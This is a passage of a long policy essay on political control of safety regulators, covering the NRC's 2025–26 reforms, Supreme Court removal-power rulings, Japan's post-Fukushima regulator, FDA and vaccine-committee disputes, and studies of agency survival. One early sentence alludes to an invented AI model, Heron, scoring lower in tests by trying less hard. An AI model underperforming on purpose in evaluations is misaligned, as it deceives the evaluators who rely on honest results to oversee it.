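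In May Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which deals with the NRC alone. It caps decisions on new reactors at 18 months and on licence renewals at 12, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). The order enforces these deadlines by limiting the hourly fees the NRC can recover from applicants for its reviews. If a review runs past its deadline, the NRC may have to pay for the extra time itself. The deadline does not force the NRC to approve anything, because a refusal also counts as a decision. But reviewers can save time by asking fewer questions, just as the testers of Heron, the invented AI model, could get a lower score by trying less hard.

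The order also requires the NRC to reconsider how it limits radiation. The NRC's rules are based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose, however small, adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. On this assumption, a thousand people who each receive one unit of radiation will suffer as many extra cancers as ten people who each receive a hundred. Because the model treats no dose as free of risk, the NRC requires operators to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already below the legal limit.

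Opponents of the model say it makes plants spend money to prevent doses smaller than people receive from natural sources, with no proof that such doses do harm. Its defenders reply that nobody has proved them harmless either, because any effect is too small for most studies to detect. The NRC considered this dispute in 2021 and kept the model. Four years later a president ordered the NRC to reconsider, and asserted in the same order that the model lacks a sound scientific basis. If the commissioners now abandon it, they may be right, but few people will believe the decision was purely scientific.

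So far they have moved cautiously. In March 2026 they adopted Part 53, an optional new route for licensing advanced reactors. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, notes that the draft required operators to have a programme for keeping the public's exposure as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), while the final rule requires only a programme to control and monitor radioactive releases. The NRC said its general radiation rules were sufficient. Campbell thinks the change could indicate how the NRC will treat ALARA elsewhere.

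Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, less than a month after signing the order. Hanson, a Democrat, had been chairman under President Biden, and his term was due to run until 2029. In January 2026 Trump made Ho Nieh chairman. The next month Nieh announced a reorganisation that he said would focus the NRC on "national priorities aimed at accelerating the safe deployment of nuclear technologies". That goal includes safety, but it also includes promoting nuclear power, which Congress had tried to assign to another agency in 1974.

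### Hearings, outside experts and staff

The NRC has since also changed most of the protections below the commissioners. On 3 November 2026 it published new hearing rules, which National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) calls the most significant since 2004. The rules sort contested cases into three tracks by complexity and set strict deadlines for finishing them. NRC staff no longer have to compile a file of documents for the hearing, so residents who oppose a plant will have to find their evidence with less help, and usually in less time. But the NRC dropped proposals to restrict non-lawyers who represent others and to make opponents argue their whole case before knowing whether the NRC would hear it.

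Two weeks later the NRC narrowed the work of the expert committee. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The NRC will no longer have to send it applications for licence renewal. The committee will also no longer regularly review the NRC's safety research, or have the right to propose a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. Commissioners can still ask it for a study. The experts will thus depend more on the commissioners to choose the questions, although an outside committee might find problems the commissioners have overlooked. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change, which takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

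The NRC is also losing experienced people. At a congressional hearing in May 2026, Commissioner Bradley Crowell said the most senior staff had left and "interns and fellows" would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. Crowell's remarks show that a commissioner could still contradict the administration in public almost a year after Hanson's dismissal and about a month before the Supreme Court's ruling.

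### Reactors that the Energy Department approves

Some reactors don't need an NRC licence. The Energy and Defense departments can authorise certain reactors built for their own purposes, and the administration has used this power to help private companies demonstrate new designs. In August 2026 the Army awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and run very small reactors on military bases, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

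A company that wants to build the same reactor as an ordinary commercial power station must still apply to the NRC, but the May 2025 order calls for a faster route for designs that either department has tested. According to Stein, the leader of the NRC's team from DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting unit, reportedly said he expected the NRC to "rubberstamp" designs the Energy Department had approved. Former commissioners and members of Congress protested.

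The rule that the NRC completed in October 2026 is milder. It lets applicants reuse test data and safety analyses from the departments' programmes, but they have to identify every difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. If a reactor has run well on a remote army base, its fuel measurements are equally valid for a plant beside a town, but the plant would need a different evacuation plan. According to FedScoop, the NRC added a passage to the final text clarifying that its safety standards stay the same, and wrote that nothing in the rule lets it "forego an independent review".

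Opponents, among them the Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy bodies in Oregon and New York, pointed out that some of the data may be classified and so kept from the public. They also worried that the departments accept different risks than a civilian regulator does. Both objections are fair. The Energy Department, which inherited the job of promoting nuclear power, now supplies part of the evidence the NRC uses to make its decisions. The NRC can still reject that evidence, but reviewers with a deadline and few senior colleagues will probably be tempted to trust it.

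### The administration's case on cost and delay

The administration thinks the NRC had become so cautious that it was doing harm. According to the May 2025 order, companies completed 133 of the civilian reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its application for design approval, which the NRC then took about three and a half years to review. A country that doesn't build nuclear plants burns more coal and gas, and the air pollution also kills people. But the public blames a regulator for accidents and hardly ever for plants that were never built, so a regulator left to itself may well require too much safety.

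A similar figure overstates the NRC's part in this. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) cites a count by the American Action Forum, a think tank, of only two plants approved under the previous framework since 1989. The count seems to include only finished reactors, because the NRC licensed several others that the companies never completed. For example, it licensed two for the Summer plant in South Carolina in 2012, and the owners abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

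The two reactors that were finished are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They also received their licences in 2012, but started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate. Most of that delay came after the NRC had licensed them. The NRC also approved NuScale's design, but the company's first customers cancelled their project in 2023 because the expected price of its electricity had risen too far. Faster licensing would help companies with less money to spend on lawyers and engineers, but it would not have saved these projects.

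The case for speed is much stronger for some changes than for others. An 18-month limit could save a developer years of interest on its loans. Narrowing the expert committee's work will save $16.1 million in total, or less than $400,000 a year after discounting and annualising, according to an NRC analysis reported by The Vanguard USA. That saving is very small compared with the harm that one missed fault in a reactor could cause.

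### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

Hanson's dismissal violated the removal protections in the 1974 law, but the Supreme Court was already close to ruling such protections unconstitutional. The table lists the main cases on whether Congress can protect officials from removal by the president.

| Case | Official | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Myers*, 1926 | A postmaster in Oregon | The president needs no consent from the Senate to dismiss him |
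| *Humphrey's Executor*, 1935 | A member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Protection upheld |
| *Wiener*, 1958 | A member of the War Claims Commission | Protection upheld |
| *Morrison*, 1988 | A prosecutor investigating senior officials | Protection upheld |
| *Free Enterprise Fund*, 2010 | Members of an accounting board under another protected agency | Double protection struck down |
| *Seila Law*, 2020 | The sole head of a consumer finance agency | Protection struck down |
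| *Trump v. Slaughter*, 2026 | A member of the FTC | Protection struck down |
| *Trump v. Cook*, 2026 | A governor of the Federal Reserve | Protection upheld |

President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to replace William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and dismissed him in one line without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt, reasoning that the FTC exercised no executive power because its work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's. Congress relied on that reasoning to create dozens of other commissions.

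The old ruling was weak because the FTC investigated companies and brought charges against them, which looks very much like executing the law. From the 1970s onwards, the court classed more and more such work as executive. By 1988 it said the FTC's powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree, but it left the old ruling in place for another 38 years.

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, and wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

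### The constitutional argument for presidential control

Supporters of the ruling begin with the text of the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in a president and makes him responsible for seeing that the laws are faithfully executed. One person can't do all that work, so he needs officers, but in the supporters' view they are his assistants and the power they exercise is his. If he cannot dismiss an officer who uses that power against his wishes, then someone no voter chose is exercising part of the presidency.

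Defenders of the president's power to dismiss officers add that the founders shared their view. When the first Congress created the first departments in 1789, James Madison argued that dismissal was part of the executive power, which lawmakers could not reduce. He described a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officers up to the president, and from the president to the community. Congress then wrote its laws assuming the president already had the power. Chief Justice Roberts treats this as settling the question, and the early presidents seem to have agreed.

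Roberts adds that if Congress could protect the FTC because its work requires impartiality, it could also protect the Commerce Department or most of the Justice Department, eventually leaving an elected president able to direct hardly anything. He argues that the Senate may refuse to confirm a president's nominees but can't make a president keep people he can't work with.

Justice Sotomayor answered in her dissent that the Constitution's only provision for dismissing officers is impeachment. The British Parliament had often limited the king's power to remove officers, and she found no sign that the founders meant to give a president more power than the king had. She read the debate of 1789 as deciding only that the president could dismiss officers when Congress had not addressed the matter. Since 1887, Congress has restricted the dismissal of commissioners through laws signed by more than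 a dozen presidents.

The historical evidence is thinner than either opinion suggests, because the founders did not discuss dismissal at the Constitutional Convention. The argument that dismissal keeps officials accountable to voters is easier to assess, and it applies better to some decisions than others. Voters can judge a president's stated support for more nuclear power, but they can hardly judge whether a nine-month valve review should have taken twelve months unless there is an accident, and the president may have left office by then.

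### What remains of independent commissions

Sotomayor listed the NRC among the commissions likely to lose their independence, though the court did not rule on it. She is very probably right, because the NRC writes binding rules and decides contested licence cases itself, and the majority treated both as executive powers.

The rest of the 1974 law survives, at least for now, but it protects much less. A president still can't appoint a fourth commissioner from his own party, but he can dismiss the members from the other party and leave their seats empty. This happened at the FTC, which had two members left, both Republicans, when the court ruled. The NRC needs three members present to do business, so a president who wants reactor licences has to keep at least three, but they could all be his allies.

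It is uncertain whether agency staff are still protected from removal. According to Jones Day (2026), the ruling doesn't directly address protections for lower-ranking officers and civil servants, but it makes it possible to argue that they too fall under the president's power. Sotomayor pointed out that Madison's chain, on which the majority relied, extends to the lowest officers. The Congressional Research Service mentions possible effects on the judges who hear cases inside agencies. If the NRC's engineers and hearing judges also lose their protection, a president could get rid of an unwelcome safety evaluation without involving the commissioners.

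The court left some room for bodies that only test and report. Roberts cited an older decision which held that investigating and informing can be "merely in aid of the legislative function". But Sotomayor's list of threatened agencies includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, so even such a body could not be sure of its independence.

Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, kept their protection from dismissal without cause in a separate ruling on the same day. Trump had tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before she took office. The court ruled five to four that the protection is constitutional, as Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains. Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Roberts and Justice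 Brett Kavanaugh joined the three liberal justices, and that Cook could not be dismissed without a hearing and evidence.

Roberts based the exception on history. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, influenced the money supply without being under the president's full control, and he regards the Federal Reserve as their successor. Sotomayor agreed that Cook should keep her post but asked why monetary policy should be the only exception. The practical reason is that, as Kavanaugh warned, even temporary doubt about the Federal Reserve's independence could destabilise the economy. But a political decision about a reactor could be disastrous too. Early Congresses left no comparable precedent for licensing reactors or AI models, so neither kind of regulator could use the exception as the court has explained it.

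### Japan before and after Fukushima

The Fukushima disaster shows the risk of keeping nuclear promotion and regulation together. Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the economy and industry ministry, which promoted nuclear power, much as CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

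The Japanese parliament set up an independent inquiry into the Fukushima accident under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan. Its July 2012 report called the accident a "profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the company that ran the plant. TEPCO and the safety agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cause a total loss of power. The agency neither made TEPCO act nor told the public. The inquiry found that regulators depended on the companies they regulated for expertise and had let them influence the rules.

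The inquiry also criticised the prime minister's office for intervening directly with the plant during the emergency and confusing the people trying to manage it. The old system had left the regulator too close to the industry and had also failed to keep politicians out of technical decisions when they were in a hurry.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced the safety agency in September 2012. It belongs to the environment ministry for administrative purposes but makes its own decisions. The prime minister appoints its five members with parliament's consent and can dismiss them only on grounds set out in law. In principle, its staff may not return to ministries that promote nuclear power. On paper, this is close to the model that the United States adopted in 1974 and that the American president began to dismantle in 2025.

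The new regulator has resisted a good deal of pressure. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2025, although successive governments wanted more and imported fuel became very expensive in 2022. In 2021 the regulator barred TEPCO from running its largest plant because of poor security, and kept the ban for more than two years. In November 2024 it rejected a reactor for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault under Tsuruga 2. The reactor's owner had applied nine years earlier. Companies complain about such long reviews, much as American developers do.

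Politicians have had more success with appointments and the law. In 2014 the government did not reappoint Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist on the commission whose strictness about geological faults had annoyed the industry, when his term ended. One of the two new members that year had recently received money from nuclear companies. Outsiders could not establish whether Shimazaki's strictness was the reason he was not reappointed, a usual difficulty when a commissioner's term expires.

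The larger change came in 2023. After the accident, parliament had limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20, and put this limit in the law that the regulator enforces. The government now wanted to stop counting the years that reactors had spent shut down for safety reviews toward the limit, so that they could run longer. The regulator's members approved their part of the plan by four votes to one. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, voted against it because he saw no new scientific finding behind the change and did not think it made reactors safer. Parliament passed the law that May. The regulator must still check old reactors at least every ten years and can stop an unsafe one, but the industry minister now decides how long they may run.

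## Political decisions on medicines and vaccines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a licensing body, like the NRC, because companies cannot legally sell a new medicine in the United States without its approval. But it has never been an independent commission. Congress gave the power to approve medicines to the health secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, who delegates it to the FDA's commissioner. The commissioner has no legal protection against being fired. The main legal limit on political control is the standard for approval, which requires a company to show that its product is safe and to supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials that it works. A secretary can overrule the FDA's scientists, but may have to defend the decision in court under that standard.

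### From trial data to a decision

A company usually tests a medicine in three phases of human trials, which grow from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients. It then sends the FDA the results and the data on individual patients. FDA doctors, statisticians and chemists rerun the company's analyses and write reviews, which the FDA publishes if it approves the product. For a difficult application, the FDA may also consult an advisory committee of outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public and take a nonbinding vote. A career official, usually the head of the office that reviewed the application, signs the decision.

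Vaccines go through one more step. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends who should receive a vaccine, and the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, decides whether to adopt the committee's advice. ACIP doesn't license vaccines, but federal laws require most private insurers and several public programmes to pay for those it recommends.

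Political appointees can change a committee's members, avoid consulting it, take a decision away from the official who would normally sign it, or openly overrule that official. In an emergency they can also use a lower standard. An emergency use authorisation requires only that a product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks.

The argument for elected control applies to medicines as well as AI models. Suppose a vaccine keeps one child out of hospital for every 20,000 who receive it. Scientists can estimate that figure, but deciding whether to recommend the vaccine to every child also means weighing cost, rare side effects and parents' freedom to choose. The argument applies to such disagreements about values, so it is much weaker when a politician disputes what the evidence shows.

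### Emergency contraception, 2003 to 2013

Plan B is a pill that can prevent pregnancy after unprotected sex. Its maker applied in April 2003 to sell it without a prescription. In December, a joint meeting of two FDA advisory committees voted 23 to 4 in favour, and the FDA's reviewers agreed. In May 2004 Steven Galson, the acting head of the FDA's drug centre, refused the application anyway. He cited a lack of data on girls under 16, according to California Healthline's *FDA Rejection of Plan B ‘Unusual,’ GAO Report Says*.

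Congress's audit office, the GAO, investigated the decision. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2005) records that Galson acknowledged to the auditors that no earlier decision of this kind had depended on adolescents' cognitive development. Senior managers had been unusually involved, and officials gave conflicting accounts of when they thought the decision had been made. The officials who would normally have signed the letter had not done so. The FDA had set no age limit on any other contraceptive, according to a summary in ScienceBlog's *GAO finds FDA got hinky on morning after decision*. The drug centre's director had not rejected such a committee's decision in ten years, according to the Austin Chronicle's *GAO Report* (2005). The FDA disputed several of the auditors' findings.

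The GAO could embarrass the FDA but not reverse its decision. Two Democratic senators had more leverage because they held up the confirmation of President Bush's nominee for commissioner until the FDA ruled on Plan B. In August 2006 the agency approved sales without a prescription to women 18 and over. In 2009 federal judge Edward Korman ordered the FDA to include 17-year-olds and to reconsider the remaining age limit.

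In December 2011 Kathleen Sebelius, President Barack Obama's health secretary, overruled the FDA's conclusion that a one-pill emergency contraceptive was safe to sell without a prescription to buyers of any age. She wrote that about a tenth of girls can become pregnant by the age of 11, and that the maker had not shown that girls so young could use the pill properly. The FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, obeyed but published her contrary conclusion. According to The Washington Times (2013), anti-abortion groups that usually opposed Obama agreed with him on this.

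Korman struck down the restrictions in April 2013. FDA Law Blog's *Federal Court Orders FDA to Approve OTC Emergency Contraception Without Restrictions* (2013) quotes him calling Sebelius's intervention "politically motivated" and "unprecedented". The government replied that the public would lose confidence in FDA approval if a judge could grant it, according to RAPS's *Judge Demolishes FDA's Plan B Appeal*. SCOTUSblog reported Korman's answer that the FDA's experts had wanted what he ordered, and that Sebelius, who "lacks any medical or scientific expertise", was the one undermining confidence. The government dropped its appeal, and in June the FDA approved the pill for all ages. *Increased Access to Emergency Contraception in Tummino is Good Policy and Good Precedent* (Miller, 2013) puts the length of the dispute at 12 years.

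The best defence of both refusals is that parents should have a say when a young girl takes such a pill. Many voters would agree, but neither Galson nor Sebelius gave that as the official reason. The law allows the FDA to require a prescription when a medicine is unsafe without a doctor's supervision, and parental authority is not part of that test. Congress could have added it, and voters could then have judged the members who supported it. If concern for parents was the real reason, both officials presented a question of values as a lack of data, which made their decisions much easier to attack.

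The committee's vote and the reviewers' conclusions did not prevent either refusal, but the auditors and the judge could compare the refusals with them.

### Hydroxychloroquine and the vaccine standard in 2020

On 28 March 2020 the FDA issued an emergency authorisation for hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for hospital patients with COVID-19 who could not join a trial. President Trump had been promoting the drug for more than a week. The evidence came mainly from laboratory work and small groups of patients, and no advisory committee discussed the authorisation in public. Rick Bright, whose agency had requested the authorisation, filed a whistleblower complaint after the administration had removed him from his post. He said political appointees had pressed for much wider access to the drug and that he had accepted the limited authorisation as a compromise.

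In early June a large British trial reported that 25.7 per cent of patients given the drug had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5 per cent of those given usual care. The FDA withdrew the authorisation on 15 June and published its reasons. The protections inside the American government had mostly failed, because weak evidence was enough to meet the emergency standard. Much of the correction came from the British trial, which American politicians did not control.

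A president may reasonably think that a dying patient should be free to try an unproven drug, and the authorisation's narrow terms fitted that argument fairly well. But Trump also predicted that the drug could transform treatment, a medical claim that the trial contradicted.

The FDA did better with vaccines. In September it sent the White House draft guidance for companies that wanted an emergency authorisation. Under the draft, at least half of a trial's participants would need two months of follow-up after their last dose, so that researchers could look for delayed side effects. This requirement made an authorisation before the election of 3 November almost impossible. Trump said he might not approve the guidance, and the White House held it back.

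FDA officials then published the same criteria on 6 October in the briefing papers for a public meeting of their vaccine committee, a route that did not depend on White House clearance. The White House cleared the guidance the same day, while Trump called it a "political hit job". Nine vaccine makers had also helped the officials by publicly promising in September not to apply without adequate data, which would have made it hard for a president who wanted an early authorisation to find a company to request one.

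The argument about values is stronger here than in the Plan B dispute. No experiment can establish that two months is the right wait, because each extra week gives more certainty about side effects but means more deaths if the vaccine works. Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November and applied for authorisation on 20 November. The company had also dropped an earlier look at its data after talking to the FDA, so a looser approach might have saved more than those 11 days. Trump could have argued openly that one month was enough, but he complained instead that the rules would prevent approval before election day, which gave the public little reason to trust his judgement about the wait.

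The FDA's committee backed Pfizer's vaccine by 17 votes to 4 on 10 December, and the FDA authorised it the next day. That day the White House chief of staff reportedly told Commissioner Stephen Hahn to authorise it by evening or resign, although Hahn disputed this account. Since the committee had already voted, the pressure could have brought the authorisation forward only slightly.

### The vaccine committee after June 2025

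On 9 June 2025 Trump's new health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of ACIP. He called them a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", although they had disclosed their conflicts of interest in detail, according to *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes* (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026). He named the first replacements two days later, whereas choosing members had historically taken about two years and involved open applications and a steering committee review.

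Senior officials who might have resisted also left. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, resigned in March 2025 after reportedly being told to leave or be fired. Senate confirmation did not protect the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, whom the White House dismissed in August, less than a month after she was confirmed. She testified that Kennedy had demanded she promise in advance to approve the new committee's recommendations, which he denied. Demetre Daskalakis, who ran the CDC's immunisation centre, resigned in protest with several colleagues.

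The new committee voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. It also voted to leave COVID-19 vaccination to individual decision, and voted 8 to 3 to do the same for hepatitis B vaccination of babies whose mothers test negative. On 5 January 2026, the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children from 17 to 11 without consulting the committee, even though Kennedy had chosen its members.

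The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had already sued. On 16 March Judge Brian Murphy suspended the new childhood schedule, the appointments of 13 committee members and every vote the new committee had taken. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), he concluded that the CDC could not change the schedule without consulting ACIP, because several statutes tie insurance and other benefits to the committee's recommendations. A separate law requires federal advisory committees to be "fairly balanced", but only six of the 15 members he counted seemed to have any meaningful experience with vaccines.

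The government had argued that no court could review the schedule. Murphy asked its lawyer whether that would still be true if the CDC told people to have lunch with someone who had measles, and the lawyer said it would. Murphy rejected this position and cited Korman's Plan B judgment to support the idea that Congress wanted such decisions to rest on specialised experience.

Kennedy's supporters reply that new administrations often replace advisers. Malone and Malone, one of whom is a suspended committee member, point out in *ACIP Goes Back to Court* that President Biden's Environmental Protection Agency dismissed all the members of two scientific committees in 2021 and that a court rejected a challenge. That precedent helps defend the dismissals, but Murphy objected to how Kennedy chose the replacements. The law protected the committee's balance, but the order did not restore the 17 dismissed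 members.

Some of the policy changes did involve values. Government lawyers called the old American schedule "a high outlier in the international community", according to *US judge blocks Kennedy’s efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy* (Christensen, Howard and McPhillips, 2026). Countries with similar evidence recommend different vaccines. The choice between vaccinating every newborn against hepatitis B and letting parents of low-risk babies decide depends partly on how much risk is acceptable. Trump had ordered the review in a published memorandum, so voters knew who was responsible.

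But Congress is elected too, and it wrote ACIP into the law. The government could have put its argument about other countries to the committee, and Murphy faulted it for not doing so, among other things. The government's lawyers also told him that the aim was to persuade more people to take widely accepted vaccines, such as the measles vaccine. Whether a shorter list does that is a factual question, and Murphy found the evidence of harm more convincing. Kennedy could have addressed his worry about industry influence by choosing vaccine experts without ties to manufacturers.

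### An appeal and an empty committee

The government filed its appeal on 29 April but did not ask the court to expedite it until 12 June. It challenged only the suspension of the 13 appointments, not the suspensions of the schedule and the votes. At a hearing on 6 October, Chief Judge David Barron said it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address", according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The legal trade press also reported the judges' doubts in *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* (Muyskens, 2026).

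One difficulty is that the law Murphy used lets a court "postpone" an agency's action, but these appointments had already taken effect. Another is that the medical groups had to argue that ACIP mainly gives advice, because the law on balanced committees applies only to advisory bodies. If ACIP's recommendations have little effect until the CDC's director adopts them, the groups will find it harder to show that its membership alone harms anyone. Malone and Malone's *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger* reports that one judge asked whether the groups would still be injured if the suspended members voted exactly as the groups wished, and their lawyer said yes. The court had not ruled by mid-November. If it sides with the government on this point, Kennedy's appointees could return while the old schedule stays in force.

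Without waiting for the courts, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii began issuing joint vaccine recommendations in September 2025, and a group of north-eastern states made similar arrangements. Fourteen states' attorneys general brought their own lawsuit in February 2026, and New York later joined it, according to tdefender's *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers to Get ‘Back to Work’*, a newsletter of the campaign group Children's Health Defense. By December 2025 eight states required the insurers they regulate to cover vaccines beyond the federal minimum. But state insurance laws do not apply to employers that pay for their workers' care directly, and these employers cover about two-thirds of people insured through their jobs.

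Meanwhile, no working committee existed to make new recommendations. The FDA approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over in August 2026. Medicare, the public insurance for older people, covers it because Congress wrote flu vaccines into the law. Private insurers do not have to cover it, so some people between 50 and 64 have paid for it themselves, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*. Older recommendations remain in force, and the insurers' trade association has promised that its members will keep covering the recommended vaccines until the end of 2027.

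Kennedy could have appointed a qualified committee during the appeal. Government lawyers say the medical groups would probably have challenged that committee too. The groups' lawyer told CNN that they would challenge any committee that was unqualified or improperly chosen. Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, a newsletter sympathetic to Kennedy's movement, reports that the CDC asked for nominations on 30 October and scheduled the next meeting for February 2027, after cancelling three.

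### What made the interference provable

The decisions took very different lengths of time to correct.

| Decision | What corrected it | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|
| Plan B refusal, 2004 | Pressure from senators, then two court judgments | 27 months for adults; nine years for all ages |
| Plan B overruling, 2011 | A court judgment | 18 months |
| Hydroxychloroquine authorisation, 2020 | Trial results | 11 weeks |
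| Withheld vaccine guidance, 2020 | Publication by FDA officials | About two weeks |
| New vaccine committee, 2025 | A court order, under appeal | Nine months to suspend the first appointments; no working committee by late 2026 |
| New childhood schedule, 2026 | A court order | Ten weeks |

Correction was quickest when officials could publish their standard themselves. Courts took longer, but unlike the GAO or an advisory committee, they could compel an unwilling government to act.

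A written record mattered in every case. The auditors noticed the missing signatures on the Plan B letter because the FDA had normal signatories and kept its files. In 2011, Hamburg's statement and Sebelius's memo showed exactly where the scientist and the politician disagreed. Murphy could see that the CDC had given no reason for bypassing ACIP except the president's instruction. Outsiders have no comparable record for the American decisions on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Even a written record can leave motives uncertain, as the conflicting accounts of the 2004 decision show.

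A public vote shows what the experts thought before a politician announced the decision. The 23 to 4 vote made it hard to present the first Plan B refusal as a close scientific call. There was no vote on hydroxychloroquine, so the public depended largely on Bright's account, which came after he had lost his post. A vote is much less informative when a politician has chosen the voters. Murphy suspended the new ACIP's 8 to 3 vote on hepatitis B because of who sat on the committee.

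Records and votes can show that a politician overruled the experts, but a court also needs a legal standard to decide whether that was allowed. Korman could ask whether Plan B was safe without a prescription, and Murphy could ask whether the CDC had consulted the committee that Congress named. The emergency standard of 2020 was so permissive that a court would have had trouble ruling the hydroxychloroquine authorisation unlawful, even though it rested on poor evidence.

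A legal challenge also needs a plaintiff who is entitled to sue. Women who wanted Plan B could show that the restriction affected them directly. The paediatricians had to rely on less obvious injuries, such as unpaid time spent explaining the new schedule to parents, and Murphy called the question of irreparable harm a "close call".

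## Studies of how agencies survive changes of government

Disputes like the one over the vaccine committee attract attention because they are unusual, while few people write about the oversight bodies that carry on as before. These disputes therefore cannot show how often a body loses its work when the government changes. Political scientists have tried to find out by following hundreds of agencies over several decades. Some count the agencies that governments abolish, while others compare an agency's legal independence with how long its heads keep their jobs.

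### How often governments end agencies

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) found that 251 of the 426 agencies the US government created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59 per cent, although the article prints 62. Scholars had long regarded American agencies as practically immortal. A well-known 1976 study of 421 agencies found that only 27 had ended, but it compared 1923 with 1973 and left out agencies that were both created and abolished between those years. Lewis avoided this mistake by using the government's official manual to list the agencies created during his period.

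Lewis treats an agency as ended if the government abolished it with all its functions, or if its name, its place in government and its functions all changed. An agency that only changes its name, or moves whole to another department, counts as surviving, so a name change like CAISI's in June 2025 does not count as an ending. Some agencies also count as ended under this rule although their work continued. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, a new board in the Transportation Department took over its remaining functions.

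An agency's yearly risk of ending was about 67 per cent higher when the sitting president and the president in office at its creation came from different parties. About 4 per cent of the agencies ended in an average year. A rough calculation from Lewis's figures gives a yearly risk of about 3 per cent when the two presidents came from the same party and 5 per cent when they came from different parties. Over a four-year term, the risks are 11 per cent and 18 per cent.

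The risk was also about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress, probably because an agency is more likely to have supporters in one of the two branches when government is divided. The yearly risk was highest, more than three times as high, for agencies that one party had created while in full control and that later faced the other party in full control.

A new majority in the House of Representatives had little clear effect on whether agencies survived unless the presidency changed hands too. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) found that Congress had a stronger influence on programmes, the particular activities it funds. The federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003 were more likely to shrink or end as the party balance in Congress moved away from that of the Congress that had enacted them. The two results are compatible because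 presidents can reorganise many agencies themselves while Congress controls the money, so an agency can survive after the programme that made it useful has ended.

British ministers seem to behave similarly. Between 1989 and 2012 they were more likely to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, and an agency's record against its performance targets made no measurable difference.

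### Whether legal protection prolongs an agency's life

In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) used nearly the same data to ask whether agencies that Congress had shielded from the president lasted longer. The table shows his estimates for the main protections.

| Legal feature | Agencies that had it | Estimated chance of surviving 50 years |
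|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 42% | 20 to 30 percentage points higher than for agencies created by executive action |
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | 9% | About 60%, compared with 20% for others |
| Fixed terms for its leaders | 14% | About 35%, compared with 25% for others |
| A limit on leaders from one party | 5% | More than twice as high as for others |

The estimate for fixed terms is the weakest, since its margin of error includes zero effect. The estimate for party limits rests on only 23 agencies. After allowing for these protections, Lewis found that agencies run by a board or commission did not last as long as agencies with a single head, contrary to what many designers of agencies assume. Agencies with a single head were about three times as likely to survive 50 years. A board or commission does not seem to protect an agency unless the law also restricts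 whom the president can appoint or dismiss.

Lewis explains the pattern by arguing that when a president can't easily change an agency's policies, those policies stay closer to what Congress prefers, so Congress has less reason to abolish the agency. He could not measure the policies of hundreds of agencies, so he assumed this effect on policy without testing it.

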